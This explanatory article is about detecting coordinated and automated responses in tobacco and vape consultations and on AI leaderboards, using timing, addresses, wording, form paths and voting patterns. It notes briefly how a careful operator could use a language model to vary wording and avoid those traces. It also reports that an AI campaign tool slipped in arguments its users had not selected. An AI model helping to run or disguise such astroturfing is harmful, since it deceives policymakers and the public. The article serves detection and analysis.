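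Nearly all the automated responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026), which describes research in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%, assuming every response included an answer to that question.

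Officials could identify the automated responses without judging anyone's opinion. Many copies of the same response came in quick succession from a few network addresses. The data also didn't fit the way the form worked. For example, a form might ask "Why do you disagree?" only after someone has disagreed, so a person who agreed could not answer that question. A program that agrees but sends its data straight to the website can answer it anyway.

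The answers were also more uniform than those of real people. All but two of the automated responses chose the same option on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. If only one sincere person in a thousand had clicked the wrong box, 90,835 people would have produced about 91 exceptions. Nearly all the automated responses also claimed the sender had heard about the consultation on social media.

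The consultation had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of the industry's arguments. Real opponents of a vape ban would agree with each other about the ban, but they would probably have skipped different questions and held different views on matters such as flavours or the age of sale.

The government mentions only automated programs, although press reports call the senders "AI bots". A simple script could have sent so many duplicates. The researchers from the universities of Edinburgh and Bath could not establish who organised the campaign or exactly what it aimed to do. A more careful operator could have used a language model to vary the wording and sent the responses slowly from many addresses, which would have avoided most of the traces that officials relied on.

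### Traces of coordination

People who sincerely hold a minority opinion act separately, responding at different times, on their own devices and in their own words. Responses from one operator, or from a group following instructions, tend to be similar in ways that a shared opinion doesn't explain.

| Trace | What coordination can look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Hundreds of responses in an hour | A popular post or a news story |
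| Network address | Many responses from a few addresses | An office or university with a shared connection |
| Wording | Identical or nearly identical text | A template letter or a shared writing tool |
| Path through the form | Combinations that the form doesn't allow | A technical fault |
| Voting record | Support for one model whatever it writes | A voter who recognises and likes its style |

Suppose a leaderboard usually receives 10 votes an hour for a small company's model. If people vote independently, an hour with 25 or more votes should occur about once every two and a half years. A burst like that is good evidence that something connected the voters, but the connection could be an enthusiastic review that sent real people to the site.

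The survey described in *Attack of the bots* shows why one suspicious sign is rarely enough to establish manipulation. It received 13 responses in six months, then more than 500 in a single hour after someone posted the link on social media. Real readers could have caused that burst, but they are much less likely to have written the 24 identical answers to a question about how using dating apps made respondents feel about themselves. In another online survey, about a fire in California, the written answers in suspicious responses made sense. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions* instead identified those responses by sudden surges, identical start or finish times, very fast completion and similar email addresses.

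On a leaderboard, the pattern of a person's votes can also reveal manipulation. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always improve one model's position, since honest votes should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. If each honest vote has an even chance of helping, about one honest voter in a million would cast 20 helpful votes in a row. But a manipulator who votes honestly half the time would help the model on only about 15 votes out of 20, and a rule that flags anyone with at least 15 helpful votes would also flag about 21 of every 1,000 honest voters.

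Comparing a voter's choices across models can help to distinguish a genuine preference from an attempt to promote one model. Someone who votes for a model because its replies are short should also prefer short replies from other models, and should like the favoured model less when its replies are long. A planted voter would choose that model however long its replies were. This comparison requires many votes per person, so it works poorly on visitors who vote only a few times.

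### When a real campaign looks the same

In 2026 the European Commission received about 88,000 responses to a consultation on tobacco rules. Dutch journalists analysed more than 65,000 of them and judged that AI had written 22,500 (35%) in full, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated* (2026) puts the share among Dutch submissions at nearly three-quarters. The journalists traced most of these texts to a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International.

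Unlike the automated responses in the UK, these responses involved real people. Posters in tobacconists' shops and emails to customers directed them to the tool, which asked a few questions and wrote a personal-sounding response for them to submit. The responses could therefore come from many addresses over several weeks, in different words. Detecting AI text shows that a tool wrote the response, but a smoker who used it may sincerely oppose stricter rules.

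The tool also influenced what people said. It let users choose from eleven "important aspects", only one of which favoured stricter regulation, and in at least 50 cases it added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected. The number of opponents may therefore be more trustworthy than the reasons they appeared to give. The Dutch advertising watchdog later ruled that the campaign fell under the country's ban on tobacco advertising (Tobacco Reporter, *Dutch Regulator Rules on PMI’s EU Consultation Campaign*, 2026). Philip Morris said it was contributing to the public debate.

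Investigators can also mistake committed people for machines. In 2019 a US health nonprofit reported that bots had probably written nearly 80% of about 1.3 million tweets about e-cigarettes and tobacco. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*, a draft of the report gave five accounts as examples, and a vaping advocate replied that at least four belonged to real people. The nonprofit answered that it had been looking for automation, which could include a real person whose account automatically repeats other people's posts. An account counted as a bot under that definition may therefore express its owner's sincere opinion.

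A large response isn't suspicious in itself. An opinion piece in The Critic points out that 18,480 replies to a consultation on taxing nicotine products is a modest number when the taxes would affect tens of millions of people, and that respondents may make similar arguments because those are the obvious ones.

When officials can't tell sincere responses from organised ones, they can separately count responses that share a template or tool, and consider each argument once, however many people submitted it. They can also ask respondents about their interests. The UK consultation required respondents to declare links to the tobacco industry, and 307 declared such links. The government summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding its policy. But declarations work only if people are honest, and the form had no equivalent question about the vaping industry.

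Stricter identity checks would stop one person from posing as thousands, but they could also discourage real people from taking part. Even without fake responses, a consultation wouldn't measure public opinion, because only people who care enough respond. In the UK consultation, people aged 45 to 54 made up 24% of individual respondents but only 13% of the population. To find out how many people support a policy, a government needs to survey randomly chosen people.
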